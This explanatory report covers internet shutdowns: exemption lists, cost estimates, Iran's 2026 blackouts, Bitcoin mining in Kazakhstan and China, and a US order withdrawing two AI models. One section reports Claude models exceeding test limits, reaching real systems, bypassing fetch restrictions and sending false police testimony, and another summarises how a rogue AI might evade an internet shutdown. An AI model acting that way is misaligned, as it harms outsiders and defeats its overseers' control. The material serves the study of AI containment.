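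### How exemptions grow

Exemption lists tend to grow as a shutdown continues. Kashmir's list almost doubled in six days, and the authorities expanded it again before scrapping it. By April 2026, Russia's list had grown to include supermarkets, an online cinema and the channel of the pro-Kremlin television presenter Vladimir Solovyov, according to Meduza's *Russia adds propagandist Vladimir Solovyov's channel to 'white list'* (2026). An earlier scheme in Iran gave 100 journalists unfiltered access in 2017. About 3,500 people had it by 2021, according to an estimate published by the website Iroon.

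Traffic data suggest the same pattern in Iran's 2026 blackouts. Almost nothing got through in the first ten days of the January shutdown, before a broad exemption system was in place. Madory found that traffic during a similar period in the spring was orders of magnitude larger and slowly growing. Kentik's totals don't separate users who had permission from those who didn't, so some of this growth may have come from the black market.

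Exceptions probably expand during a shutdown because each excluded group has a good argument for being let back in, and the arguments get stronger as the weeks pass. Iran's communications minister acknowledged that around 10 million people depended on the digital economy. Madory warns that exceptions can also prolong a shutdown, because they relieve the pressure to end it. Once the most influential businesses are back online, they have less reason to campaign for everyone else. In Egypt, access narrowed instead when the one provider still online also went offline, but that shutdown lasted less than a week.

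Longer lists are also harder to police. According to a source quoted in Meduza's *Russia's Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026), a site in Russia can win approval as an online shop and later host a VPN. The ministry responded by asking hosting companies to keep approved services on separate blocks of addresses. Iran's identity checks did not prevent workarounds either. Internet Pro SIM cards were soon reported to be on sale on the black market, according to Gulf News' *Digital bomb*.

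## What does a shutdown cost, and does the cost restrain governments?

Published methods for estimating the cost of a national shutdown give figures from a few hundredths of a percent of a country's daily output to more than 10 percent. Even costs at the high end don't seem to deter a government that thinks a war or its own survival is at stake. Economic pressure has helped some businesses win exemptions, but there is much less evidence that it brings everyone else back online.

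### How researchers estimate the cost

Most published figures go back to a method from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. (Its author, Darrell West, is not the army lawyer who wrote about American emergency powers.) West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, examined 81 shutdowns in 19 countries over 12 months. The basic formula is:

Cost = daily output × internet-dependent share × share of access lost × days × (1 + multiplier)

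Daily output is a country's annual gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year, divided by 365. The internet-dependent share is the part of GDP that comes from the digital economy. West used 5.6 percent for India and an average of 4.9 percent for developing countries. The share of access lost is 100 percent in a national blackout. For a regional cut, West used the share of the population living in the area, and for a mobile cut, the share of people with mobile subscriptions.

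The multiplier is meant to account for losses in the rest of the economy. West took a value of 1.54 from research estimating that each internet job supports 1.54 jobs elsewhere, which makes the total about two and a half times the direct loss. This is probably the weakest step, because the ratio describes how many jobs depend on the internet industry in normal times, and most of those jobs do not disappear when the connection fails for a day.

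The formula also counts every missed sale as lost for good, although a customer who can't order shoes on Monday may order them on Thursday. On the other hand, West left out lost tax revenue, lower worker productivity and damage to business confidence, which makes the result too low. West therefore called the $2.4 billion total conservative.

Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016) estimated that a full shutdown costs $23.6 million a day per 10 million people in highly connected countries, $6.6 million in moderately connected ones and $0.6 million in poorly connected ones. In its worked examples, the cost was between 0.4 and 1.9 percent of daily GDP. Deloitte based its figures on academic estimates of how internet access raises output over longer periods, and warned that they might be an upper bound for very short shutdowns. Facebook, whose services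 governments often block, commissioned the study.

NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool* lets anyone produce what the company calls "rough estimates". It builds on the Brookings method and a similar one from CIPESA, an African internet-policy group. Top10VPN, a website that reviews VPNs, runs its own list of shutdowns through the tool to produce an annual global total. These estimates share most of their assumptions, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

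The Internet Society's NetLoss calculator uses a statistical link between shutdowns and national output, rather than assuming that a fixed part of the economy stops. Governments often cut the internet during unrest, and unrest damages the economy anyway, so the effect of the shutdown itself is hard to isolate. Internet Society (2025) describes a method that first predicts shutdowns from conflicts, elections and earlier shutdowns, then tests how the predicted shutdowns relate to GDP. This works only if elections and earlier shutdowns have no direct effect on the economy, which is debatable because investors often wait for an election result before spending money.

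NetLoss produces far lower figures. In the Internet Society's illustration, a 10-day total shutdown in India costs about $83 million, or 0.03 percent of output over those days. Applying West's 5.6 percent to the same output would give $15.6 billion before any multiplier, nearly 190 times as much.

NetLoss multiplies the loss by the share of that year's shutdowns that were of the same type, which was 35 percent in the Indian example. This step is hard to justify, because the estimated cost of an identical blackout would have been lower if governments had blocked more apps that year.

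### A worked estimate for Iran

Iran's spring 2026 blackout is a good case for applying the formula because the inputs are public. *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), by ASL19, a digital-rights group that works on Iran, starts with an International Monetary Fund estimate of $371.2 billion for the country's annual GDP, or about $1.02 billion a day. A deputy communications minister had put the digital economy at about 4 percent of output, so the direct loss is roughly $41 million a day, or $3.6 billion over the full 88 days.

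The result changes a lot with the assumptions. Each row below makes one change to that calculation.

| Change | Cost per day | Cost over 88 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | $41 million | $3.6 billion |
| 5 percent of output depends on the internet | $51 million | $4.5 billion |
| Half of the digital economy keeps working | $20 million | $1.8 billion |
| Add the Brookings multiplier | $103 million | $9.1 billion |
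| Use 1 percent of GDP, from Deloitte's medium-connectivity example | $10 million | $0.9 billion |
| Use 0.03 percent of GDP, from the NetLoss example | $0.3 million | $27 million |

The last row is only a rough comparison. NetLoss adjusts GDP for local prices, which would give a higher figure for Iran.

The third row probably matters most for Iran. The basic formula assumes the whole digital economy stops, but banking and delivery services continued on the domestic network. Nobody has measured how much business the domestic network saved.

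### The global total

Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* estimates the worldwide cost for that year at $19.7 billion, from 212 major shutdowns in 28 countries. The cost was $7.69 billion in 2024 and $24.61 billion in 2022.

Russia accounts for most of the change. It made up $11.9 billion of the 2025 worldwide total. A single Russian measure, which let only about the first 16 kilobytes of many Western web pages load, accounted for $3.73 billion of that total. Top10VPN treated the measure as a platform outage and calls the resulting estimate a high-level approximation.

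Top10VPN stops counting a social media block after 365 days because it assumes that users have moved to other services by then. This is reasonable for estimating new losses, but it means that a government can lower its estimated cost by leaving a block in place. For example, Top10VPN no longer counts the blocks that raised Russia's 2022 figure.

By contrast, the Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* page showed a combined loss of $82.9 million over 12 months in early 2026. Top10VPN's total is almost 240 times as large, partly because it includes many more platform blocks and slowdowns. But even without Russia, its total would be more than 90 times the Internet Society's, so most of the remaining difference probably comes from the method.

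The true cost is probably between the two estimates. The Brookings approach doesn't account for people postponing purchases rather than abandoning them. NetLoss seems too low for a long blackout, when businesses lose customers permanently. Its estimate for one day in Bangladesh in 2024 is $410,943. The Internet Society itself calls this figure conservative and says it excludes cascading losses among freelancers and small firms.

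### Estimates for Iran in 2026

Monitors, business groups and the government have published estimates of what internet shutdowns cost Iran. Bouscaren's *Internet blackout causes huge damage to Iran economy* (2026) and ThePrint's *Iran’s 70-day internet blackout cripples businesses, threatens mass layoffs* (2026) give NetBlocks' estimates. RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians* reports the Chamber of Commerce's figures, and Financial Tribune's *Digital Economy in Iran Suffers $374m Loss During War* reports the communications ministry's. bne IntelliNews' *Iran's digital economy loses up to IRR7 quadrillion in 70 days* (2026) gives a broader range from the Iran Blockchain Association. For the January blackout, Fox News quotes Simon Migliano, a privacy-industry researcher who used NetBlocks' tool.

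| Who produced it | Period | Estimate | What it leaves out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migliano | January blackout | More than $780 million | Losses from the strict filtering that followed | Fox News |
| NetBlocks | First 70 days of the spring blackout | More than $2.6 billion | Later business failures | ThePrint |
| ASL19 | 66 days across both blackouts | More than $2.5 billion | Indirect losses | ASL19 |
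| Chamber of Commerce | Each day, as of April | $30–40 million direct; $70–80 million in all | Losses after service returns | RFE/RL |
| Iran Blockchain Association | About 70 days | $1.66–3.88 billion | Firms outside the digital economy | bne IntelliNews |
| Communications ministry | About 40 days of war | $91 million in lost revenue | Firms outside technology; the later weeks of the blackout | Financial Tribune |

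The agreement around $40 million a day is weaker evidence than it looks, because NetBlocks seems to have multiplied a fixed daily rate by the number of days. Its total was $1.8 billion after 48 days and $2.6 billion after 70, which is about $37 million a day in both cases, and it had used almost the same rate in January. The rate did not fall as more businesses got back online or rise as others ran out of money.

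Exchange rates add more uncertainty. In January Iran's communications minister put the daily loss at 50 trillion rials. Baghishov (2026), in *Iran tallies financial toll of widespread internet blackouts*, converted that to about $50 million. ASL19 got $38 million at one exchange rate, and the open-market rate it cites would give $32 million.

The ministry's wartime estimate is the outlier, at only $2.2 million a day for digital businesses. The ministry attributes the low figure to the domestic network, which stayed up, and to companies that had moved their databases to Iranian data centres after January. This is probably partly true, because the ministry puts January's losses at $111 million over about ten days, or about five times the wartime daily figure. But the ministry was assessing a network it oversees, and its estimate is hard to reconcile with the reports of mass layoffs.

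### Harm that output figures miss

Afghanistan's two-day blackout in September 2025 shows that a money estimate can capture little of the harm a shutdown does. Deloitte's rate for poorly connected countries would put the cost at about $5 million for Afghanistan's population of more than 40 million. According to Schneier on Security, communities still recovering from a major earthquake lost emergency communications. The shutdown also grounded flights and interrupted banking.

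GDP is a poor measure of these harms. An ambulance call has no market price, so a death after a failed call adds almost nothing to the estimated cost. A late payment may leave annual output unchanged even if it kept a family from buying food that week. The least connected countries get the lowest estimates, but they may have the fewest alternatives when the network fails.

Even a small shutdown can affect essential services. For a military parade in March 2015, Pakistan's authorities had operators switch off mobile service within five kilometres of the site. West reports that this affected a major hospital and an airport near Islamabad. Shutdowns can also harm other countries. The Internet Society points out that Sudan's 2013 shutdown also cut off Chad, which relied on Sudan for its international connection. A cost estimate based on Sudan's GDP would omit Chad's losses.

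During the spring blackout in Iran, many people could not find out whether their relatives had survived the heaviest bombing. This was among the blackout's most serious effects, but none of the estimates in the table includes it.

### Expensive shutdowns that governments kept going

Past shutdowns offer little evidence that the most expensive ones tend to be short, or that governments that have suffered large losses are slower to try again. Both should be true if cost strongly limited shutdowns.

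Iran's leaders already knew roughly what a shutdown would cost. In July 2025 the communications minister told parliament that a month of restrictions around that summer's war had cost about $170 million and shrunk the digital economy by 30 percent, according to Iran International's *Internet cuts cost Iran tech jobs and $170m in losses, minister says* (2025). The authorities imposed a national blackout less than six months later, and a much longer one the month after the first one ended.

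During the January blackout, *Why Iran can't afford to shut down the internet forever* argued that economic damage limited how long the country could stay offline. The argument is partly right, since the spring blackout did end, but it lasted 88 days, so the limit is very loose. A government facing a protest or an air war only needs to keep the internet off for as long as the danger lasts.

Other governments have also accepted large losses. Top10VPN estimates that shutdowns in Myanmar cost $1.89 billion in 2025, and at least one of them ran all year. Its count of hours of disruption worldwide rose from 19,207 in 2019 to 120,095 in 2025. Some of that increase comes from counting overlapping restrictions separately, but publicising the losses has not reversed the trend.

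Some of the quickest reversals involved cheap shutdowns. Nepal lifted its 2025 block on 26 platforms after four days. West's method values a national app block at 0.23 percent of daily GDP before the multiplier, so the four days would have cost less than 1 percent of one day's output. The direct economic loss is very unlikely to have been the main reason the government gave way. Schneier on Security similarly says that international condemnation, not cost, worked in Mauritius and South Sudan.

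Afghanistan is harder to interpret. The disruption to banks and flights would have given the Taliban a good reason to restore service after 48 hours, but we don't know whether that was why they did. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimated that Egypt's 2011 shutdown cost $90 million over five days, but it made that estimate afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the cost influenced the government.

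These comparisons are seriously limited because they include only governments that went ahead with a shutdown. Cost may well deter others, especially in rich countries with large digital economies. It may also encourage narrower shutdowns. In 2025, Jordan restricted only messaging apps during exams, for at most 90 minutes at a time and only on a few cell towers near exam centres. Top10VPN considered the effect too small to include in its totals.

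### Why Iran's blackout ended

Iran's reopening in May 2026 is the best available evidence that economic loss can help end a shutdown. Porter (2026), in *Internet restored to tens of millions in Iran after three-month blackout*, reports that a cyberspace task force voted to let the public back online. President Masoud Pezeshkian approved the decision, although some hardliners tried to nullify it. The communications minister said in a statement that Iranians deserved "a dynamic economy" and free communication.

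The timing also allows for an economic explanation. A ceasefire had been in place since April 8, so the blackout outlasted the fighting by nearly seven weeks. If the war had been the only reason for the blackout, the authorities could have restored service much sooner.

However, the losses do not explain the timing of the reopening, because they had been building up for three months. On May 19, a week before service returned, the government still could not say when the blackout would end, according to Euronews' *Tehran's tiered internet leaves most Iranians in the dark 82 days on* (2026). The government was also negotiating with the United States, and a lower risk of renewed war would have weakened the security case for staying offline. In April, NetBlocks' director, Alp Toker, told Bouscaren that economic damage was pushing the government to reopen, while fear of dissent and espionage was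 holding it back.

Resentment of unequal access may also have mattered. Iran's first vice president said in April that "class-based internet" went against the government's commitment to justice. When service returned, one journalist praised people who had refused to buy the premium version. A record of the task force's discussion would be much better evidence than another cost estimate, but none seems to be public.

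The evidence that business pressure won exemptions is stronger. ASL19 traces Internet Pro, the paid scheme for approved users, to meetings between digital-economy organisations and senior officials after the January shutdown. News of the scheme emerged days before the war began. On April 12, business leaders presented their losses at a Chamber of Commerce meeting, and the next day the chamber confirmed that 91,000 holders of commercial cards would be invited to register. The scheme was already rolling out, so that meeting cannot have caused it, but the earlier lobbying probably did.

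Such exemptions only partly solve the problem. Mehdi Omidvar, a spokesman for Iran's trade guilds, pointed out that a shop with internet access still can't sell online to customers who have none. Even the general reopening was incomplete. *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026), by the conflict-tracking organisation ACLED, reported that connections in early June were extremely slow and many platforms were still restricted.

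### Who pays and who decides

The people who lose most from a shutdown usually have little say in it. In Iran the heaviest losses fell on small online sellers. Afshin Kolahi, who heads the Chamber of Commerce's commission on the knowledge-based economy, said that 300,000 to 500,000 people in small internet-dependent businesses could lose their jobs, and that few of them had insurance. The vice president for women's affairs warned that women would suffer disproportionately, because most self-employed people who sell through social media are women.

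One product designer travelled 30 hours by bus to the Turkish border and then on to the city of Van to send his work over a hotel's internet. His company still lost contracts because it could not tell clients it would miss a deadline. A cost formula does not include his travel, and the damage to the company's reputation may last for years.

Officials with white SIM cards could order or prolong a blackout without losing their own connection. The same could happen in an AI halt if officials kept access to models that everyone else had lost.

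Some companies can profit from restrictions. In 2016 Saudi Arabia blocked calling and messaging features on apps such as WhatsApp and Skype, reportedly because they were reducing telecoms companies' revenue. West estimated that the block cost the country $465 million. In Iran, telecoms companies lost revenue from ordinary customers but could sell Internet Pro at far higher prices. One user told Porter that five gigabytes cost about $12.50.

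The main reason cost restrains governments so weakly is probably that the people who order a shutdown are not the ones who pay for it. A national loss of $40 million a day matters less to a leader who expects to keep power and internet access while shopkeepers bear the loss. It would matter more if the losses quickly reached the army's payroll or the government's own banks, which are among the first things officials try to protect.

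Kolahi asked officials at the April meeting what cost-benefit analysis they had done before cutting the internet. He also posted his estimates on X. Rudaw reports that some Iranian social media users responded by accusing him of helping the enemy.

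## Does cutting the network stop the computers?

Cutting an AI data centre's internet connection would almost at once stop customers from using the chatbots and other models it runs. But the chips could keep computing, so a training run could continue almost unaffected.

### What training and inference need from outside

A training run needs fast links inside the site much more than it needs the internet. Before the run starts, the developer copies the software and training data onto storage near the chips. Thousands of chips then process different parts of the data and have to combine their results before each adjustment to the model weights, so a break in the internal links would stall the run. The outside connection mostly lets engineers log in, check progress and save copies of the model elsewhere. The calculation could continue without it, though a fault could become a real problem if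 fixing it required someone who works remotely.

Some training depends more on the network. A run spread over several data centres needs the links between them, though these may be private lines that an order to public internet providers would not cut. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training software rewards success. If some of those tasks used live websites, the developer would have to drop the tasks or build offline copies of the sites.

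Anthropic's recent security changes are good evidence that much AI computing can run without open internet access. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Fortune (2026) says the change cuts off most outbound traffic, so some approved connections presumably remain. Anthropic made the change to prevent theft and escapes, not to test whether computing could be halted. Still, most of its reinforcement learning was running again by the end of August, after a pause of several weeks for the riskier tasks.

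Public inference is different because requests and answers have to travel over the network. If the connection fails in either direction, customers get no answers. The servers stay on, though, and staff at the site could still use the model. The company could also give the idle chips other work, so cutting off customers might free up capacity for training.

A small remaining connection could matter a lot, because text takes so little data. A link of one megabit per second, far slower than most home broadband, can carry about 40 pages of plain text a second. Model weights are much larger, but a top open model of about one terabyte would take only 22 hours to copy out at 100 megabits per second. A cut that looked nearly complete in traffic data could therefore leave a model available to a few favoured users, or give someone time to move it.

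### Anthropic's disconnected evaluations

Anthropic has both halted workloads and cut network access on its own systems. On July 23, 2026, it began reviewing records of its cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well a model can attack computer systems. It found signs that its model Claude might have reached the real internet, and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day. Through the review, Anthropic identified three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems.

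In October, Anthropic cut off its AIs' internet access during tests. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. According to Loupia's *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police false testimony about an unsolved murder during a test, and nobody noticed for two months.

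*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. According to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the suspension applies until the company can guarantee control of its agents. The models can still run and take any test that does not need the live web, but they can no longer use it to affect outsiders' systems, which was the immediate danger.

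An otherwise disconnected test of an AI model usually still needs a connection to the model. Anthropic's August guidance for cybersecurity evaluations allows the test environment to connect only to the model's API, the interface through which software sends the model requests. That traffic need not cross the public internet when the test is run inside the company, but it probably would for an outside evaluator. A national shutdown could therefore interrupt independent safety tests while the developer's own training continued.

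Network isolation can also fail. In the July incidents, evaluators told the models they had no internet access, but a third-party test environment had a live connection by mistake. OpenAI has separately disclosed that its models used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed test environment. In some of the cases Anthropic reported in October, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

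A government that shuts down the internet has to worry about people getting around the shutdown, while someone disconnecting an AI agent also has to worry about the agent itself doing so. The evidence on this risk is mixed. Anthropic judged that the October cases had minimal real-world impact. It also searched its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models and found no case of a model breaking out of its test environment to reach forbidden outside resources, although models did exploit some configuration mistakes.

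### Kazakhstan's miners go offline

Nobody has published comparable measurements for AI data centres during a national shutdown. The closest large-scale evidence comes from Bitcoin mining, because the network's total computing speed, the hash rate, is public.

Bitcoin mining machines, or rigs, make huge numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle. Whoever finds an answer first adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's records and earns new bitcoin. A new puzzle starts about every ten minutes. A rig needs very little data, but it has to receive each new puzzle and send a winning guess before another miner does. Many miners join pools, which combine rigs in different places and share the income.

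The hash rate is the number of guesses the machines make per second. Analysts infer it from how often answers appear and from what pools receive from their members, so a rig that keeps running without a connection drops out of the total just as an unplugged one would.

In January 2022, protests that began over the price of liquefied gas spread across Kazakhstan, and the internet went down in stages. Cloudflare (2022) found that mobile traffic, which makes up roughly 75 percent of the country's internet traffic, was already well below normal at about 14:30 UTC on January 4. The nationwide shutdown came the next day, and traffic fell from 10:45 UTC, according to the Internet Society's *National shutdown*. Crypto News Australia's *Bitcoin Hashrate Falls 12% Amid Kazakhstan Internet Shutdown* reports that connectivity fell to 2 percent of normal.

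Mining fell within hours. Larry Cermak, of the cryptocurrency news site The Block, told Fortune (2022) that 12 percent of Bitcoin's worldwide computing power had disappeared. The table adds figures from TechSpot's *Bitcoin's global hashrate tumbles after Kazakhstan shuts off country's internet*, The Block's *Bitcoin mining pool hashrates fall amid Kazakhstan internet shutdown* and Inquirer's *Bitcoin network power drops as Kazakhstan shutdown hits crypto miners*. A petahash is a thousand trillion guesses.

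| What fell | Size of the fall | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Global hash rate, a few hours into the shutdown | 12% | Fortune |
| Global hash rate, from about 205,000 to 177,330 petahashes per second | 13.5% | TechSpot |
| AntPool | 11.6% | The Block |
| F2Pool | 12.8% | The Block |
| ViaBTC | 19.2% | The Block |
| Major pools, from late Tuesday to 12:15 GMT on Thursday | About 14% | Inquirer |

The pool figures are probably better evidence than the early global totals. Bitcoin's miners find about 144 answers a day, at uneven intervals because of luck. An estimate based only on six hours of answers would typically be off by about 17 percent, which is more than the fall Cermak reported. Pools can measure their members' work more closely, and the figures for several pools popular with Kazakh miners fell at the same time.

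Kazakhstan had 18 percent of global mining in August 2021, according to Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance figures cited by Cheddar. If that share still held in January, a fall of 13.5 percent would mean about three-quarters of the country's mining had dropped out. The rest may have had working connections, or Kazakhstan's share may have shrunk since August. Alex de Vries, an economist who tracks Bitcoin's energy use, thought the loss could exceed 12 percent because that figure covered only the first few hours. But major pools were down about 14 percent a day later, so the loss does not seem to have grown much.

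None of this shows whether the rigs were switched off. Jaran Mellerud of Arcane Research, quoted by bne IntelliNews, said that miners could in theory work without the internet, but that in practice all of Kazakhstan's machines "should be turned off". He was stating an expectation rather than reporting an observation, but it is a sensible expectation because a disconnected miner pays for electricity and earns nothing. An AI developer in the middle of a training run has an incentive to keep the machines running, since the work keeps its value while the site is offline.

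Cryptonewz's *Kazakhstan Teaches Bitcoin Miners a Lesson as Chaos Affects BTC Hashrate*, a fairly weak source, reports that Bitcoin's hashrate rose slightly on the night of January 5 as internet access returned in some regions. The pools' losses on January 6 suggest that most of the missing rigs were still offline. The shutdown did not damage the rigs, so their owners could start earning again as soon as they had a connection. Some miners in Kazakhstan nevertheless hinted that they might move elsewhere.

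### China's ban and the machines that moved

China went much further in 2021 by banning mining. Its mining industry had long been the world's largest, and The Block describes the resulting fall in the global hash rate as far more dramatic than the one caused by Kazakhstan's shutdown. Miners could not wait out the ban as they could a network cut, so they had to stop, hide or leave.

After China's ban, many miners took their machines abroad. By August 2021 the United States had more than 34 percent of global mining, and Kazakhstan was second. Cheap electricity attracted miners to neighbouring Kazakhstan, and TechSpot cites an estimate that they moved at least 87,849 rigs there from China. Electricity demand in Kazakhstan rose by about 8 percent that year, which caused shortages and blackouts in six regions.

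The estimate of 87,849 rigs moved to Kazakhstan probably covers only part of the mining there. A good rig at the time made about 100 trillion guesses per second, so that many rigs would have supplied about 8,800 petahashes per second. The global hash rate fell by almost 28,000 petahashes per second when Kazakhstan went offline, so most of the lost computing must have come from other rigs. These could have been new, already in the country, or moved there without being counted.

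Global mining recovered in well under a year. Cheddar dates China's ban to the spring of 2021, and Crypto News Australia reports that the global hash rate reached an all-time high in the first days of January 2022, just before Kazakhstan's shutdown. The hash rate does not show how much of the recovery came from relocated rigs and how much from new ones. Some miners may also have kept mining secretly in China, since a rig uses little data and its owner can disguise where the traffic comes from.

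Bitcoin's design encourages this kind of recovery. When miners leave the network, the remaining ones can produce new coins more easily, so a ban in one country makes mining elsewhere more profitable. If a government halted only some AI companies, the others would have a similar incentive to expand, because customers who lost access to one company's model could pay for a rival's.

### Where mining differs from AI

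Cryptocurrency mining is probably harder to suppress than frontier AI training. Each mining rig is small and works independently, so an owner can put a few in a warehouse, or move a thousand by lorry, without having to rebuild a network. The operator of a training cluster could move its chips too, but would have to rebuild the fast links between them somewhere with enough power and cooling, so a quick and secret move is much less likely.

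The owner of a large AI data centre is also much easier to identify than a Bitcoin miner. Miners can earn bitcoin without giving their names, and many are unknown to the authorities.

The comparison is much closer for a stolen or downloaded model, which needs only a few chips and may have an anonymous owner. A copied model is also easier to move than a mining rig, because someone can send the weights over the internet to another country and rent chips there. So China's experience is a better guide to what might happen if a government banned the use of a widely available model than if it halted a few large training runs.

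Within hours of Kazakhstan's shutdown, anyone could see roughly how much computing had dropped out of the mining network, though not whether the rigs were still running. AI has no comparable public measure, so a government that saw its country's internet traffic fall to zero could not tell from that whether a disconnected data centre had stopped training.

### Turning off the whole internet

Disconnecting one data centre would do little against an AI that had already copied itself to machines around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, considers shutting down the entire internet. This would be meant to stop the AI from spreading further and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer assumes that the AI poses an imminent, catastrophic threat, and looks for measures that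 the United States could take alone and at short notice.

One approach is to attack BGP routing. The internet's backbone belongs to very large companies called Tier 1 providers, which carry each other's traffic for free. If they all withdrew their routes at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But there is no published list of these companies, and Vermeer thinks most of them are probably based outside the United States. The US government would have to gain control of nearly all of them at the same time. Forcing only the American ones to withdraw their routes might just cut the United States off from the rest of the world. Monitoring systems would also detect the change and might automatically reverse it.

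A government could instead tamper with the security certificates that some networks use to check routes. Five regional registries anchor that system, so the government would have far fewer organisations to control. Revoking the right certificates would make a provider's routes invisible to every network that checks them. But few networks run these checks. In a small 2022 survey of participants in a routing-security initiative, only 15 percent had reviewed or tested an early version of the software.

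Vermeer considers the domain name system, or DNS, an easier target. DNS translates website names into numerical addresses, and it relies on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations. Nine of these organisations have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But the 13 servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and many other machines keep their own records of the answers. If the root servers were shut down, most lookups would probably fail only after about a day, which is a long time if an AI is actively spreading.

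Worse, an AI might not need DNS at all, since Vermeer points out that it could use numerical addresses directly. This objection seems decisive because even an ordinary program can store a list of addresses, and copies of the AI could exchange theirs before DNS stopped working. Shutting down DNS would then cut people off from most websites without disconnecting the AI.

The remaining approach is to physically disconnect the infrastructure. Networks pass traffic to one another in buildings called internet exchange points, and submarine cables carry more than 99 percent of traffic between continents. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and over 600 active or planned cables. Disconnecting them all would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous international agreement. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables could disrupt a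 significant majority of traffic, but satellites, connections within countries and the private networks of large content companies would keep working.

His doubts about routing are harder to assess. He suggests that a highly capable AI could set up new routes through smaller networks it controlled. It might, but it would have to take over routers as well as ordinary servers, and the remaining links might be slow. Slow links would be enough for short messages between copies of the AI, but would make large model weights harder to move. A partial shutdown might therefore hinder an AI's spread more than its coordination.

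A worldwide internet shutdown would cause enormous collateral damage. Vermeer lists industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and military functions among those that depend on the internet. National shutdowns give only a limited idea of the consequences, because the rest of the world keeps working and the government can exempt its own banks and hospitals. In a worldwide shutdown, there would be no unaffected countries to help, and exemptions would be dangerous because an AI might already be inside an exempt system.

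Vermeer also considers nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which could damage electronics, including the computers themselves, with an electromagnetic pulse. But it might take about 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse, data centre buildings might shield the computers inside, and other nuclear powers could mistake the operation for an attack. If the computers are in known places, he thinks narrower measures such as cutting power to a group of data centres would probably be better.

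He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide, so governments should concentrate on prevention and agree on plans with other countries before a crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants playing senior American officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The exercise suggests that governments would also need to prepare to work out who was responsible, which was key to shaping the international response.

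Even a successful global shutdown would only contain the AI. Its copies would stay on the machines they had reached, and people would have to find and remove them without the internet to coordinate the work. If they restored service before removing every copy, the rest could reconnect, much as infected Egyptian computers rejoined a botnet when the country came back online in 2011.

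## What happened when the US government ordered two AI models withdrawn in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and less than five hours later the company had cut off customers' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned on July 1. This is the clearest case so far of a government halting an AI model in wide use, though it stopped only customers' access and Anthropic did not have to switch off any hardware.

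### From launch to ultimatum

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets chosen organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

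Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way past those safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

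Accounts of June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had heard nothing about a national security threat before officials gave it 90 minutes to act. Either way, Anthropic let that deadline pass and withdrew the models only after receiving a written order.

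Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order. Its main demand, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that Anthropic obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, set no end date and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

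### How long the cutoff took

We can time this halt unusually well. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) gives the minute the letter arrived. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserve status notices from Anthropic and from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The best evidence is in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which includes the log of a script that Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, ran to send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute until it stopped answering.

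| Eastern Time, June 12 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:00 pm | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take down both models |
| 5:21 pm | The letter arrives |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:01 pm | Willison can still use Fable 5 |
| 9:26 pm | AWS says Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions |
| 9:57 pm | Fable 5 answers Willison for the last time |
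| 9:59 pm | Willison's next request fails |

The cutoff came 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter and about nine hours after the phone call. This timing comes from one user's record, so other customers may have lost access somewhat earlier or later. Axios also reports that customers lost access at about 10 pm.

Anthropic has not explained how it spent those hours. Willison's access ended between one request and the next, so Anthropic probably spent most of the time reading the order, arguing with officials and telling partners rather than cutting off access. Egypt's 20-minute cut in 2011 is a poor comparison because its operators had days of warning, while Anthropic had a few hours at most.

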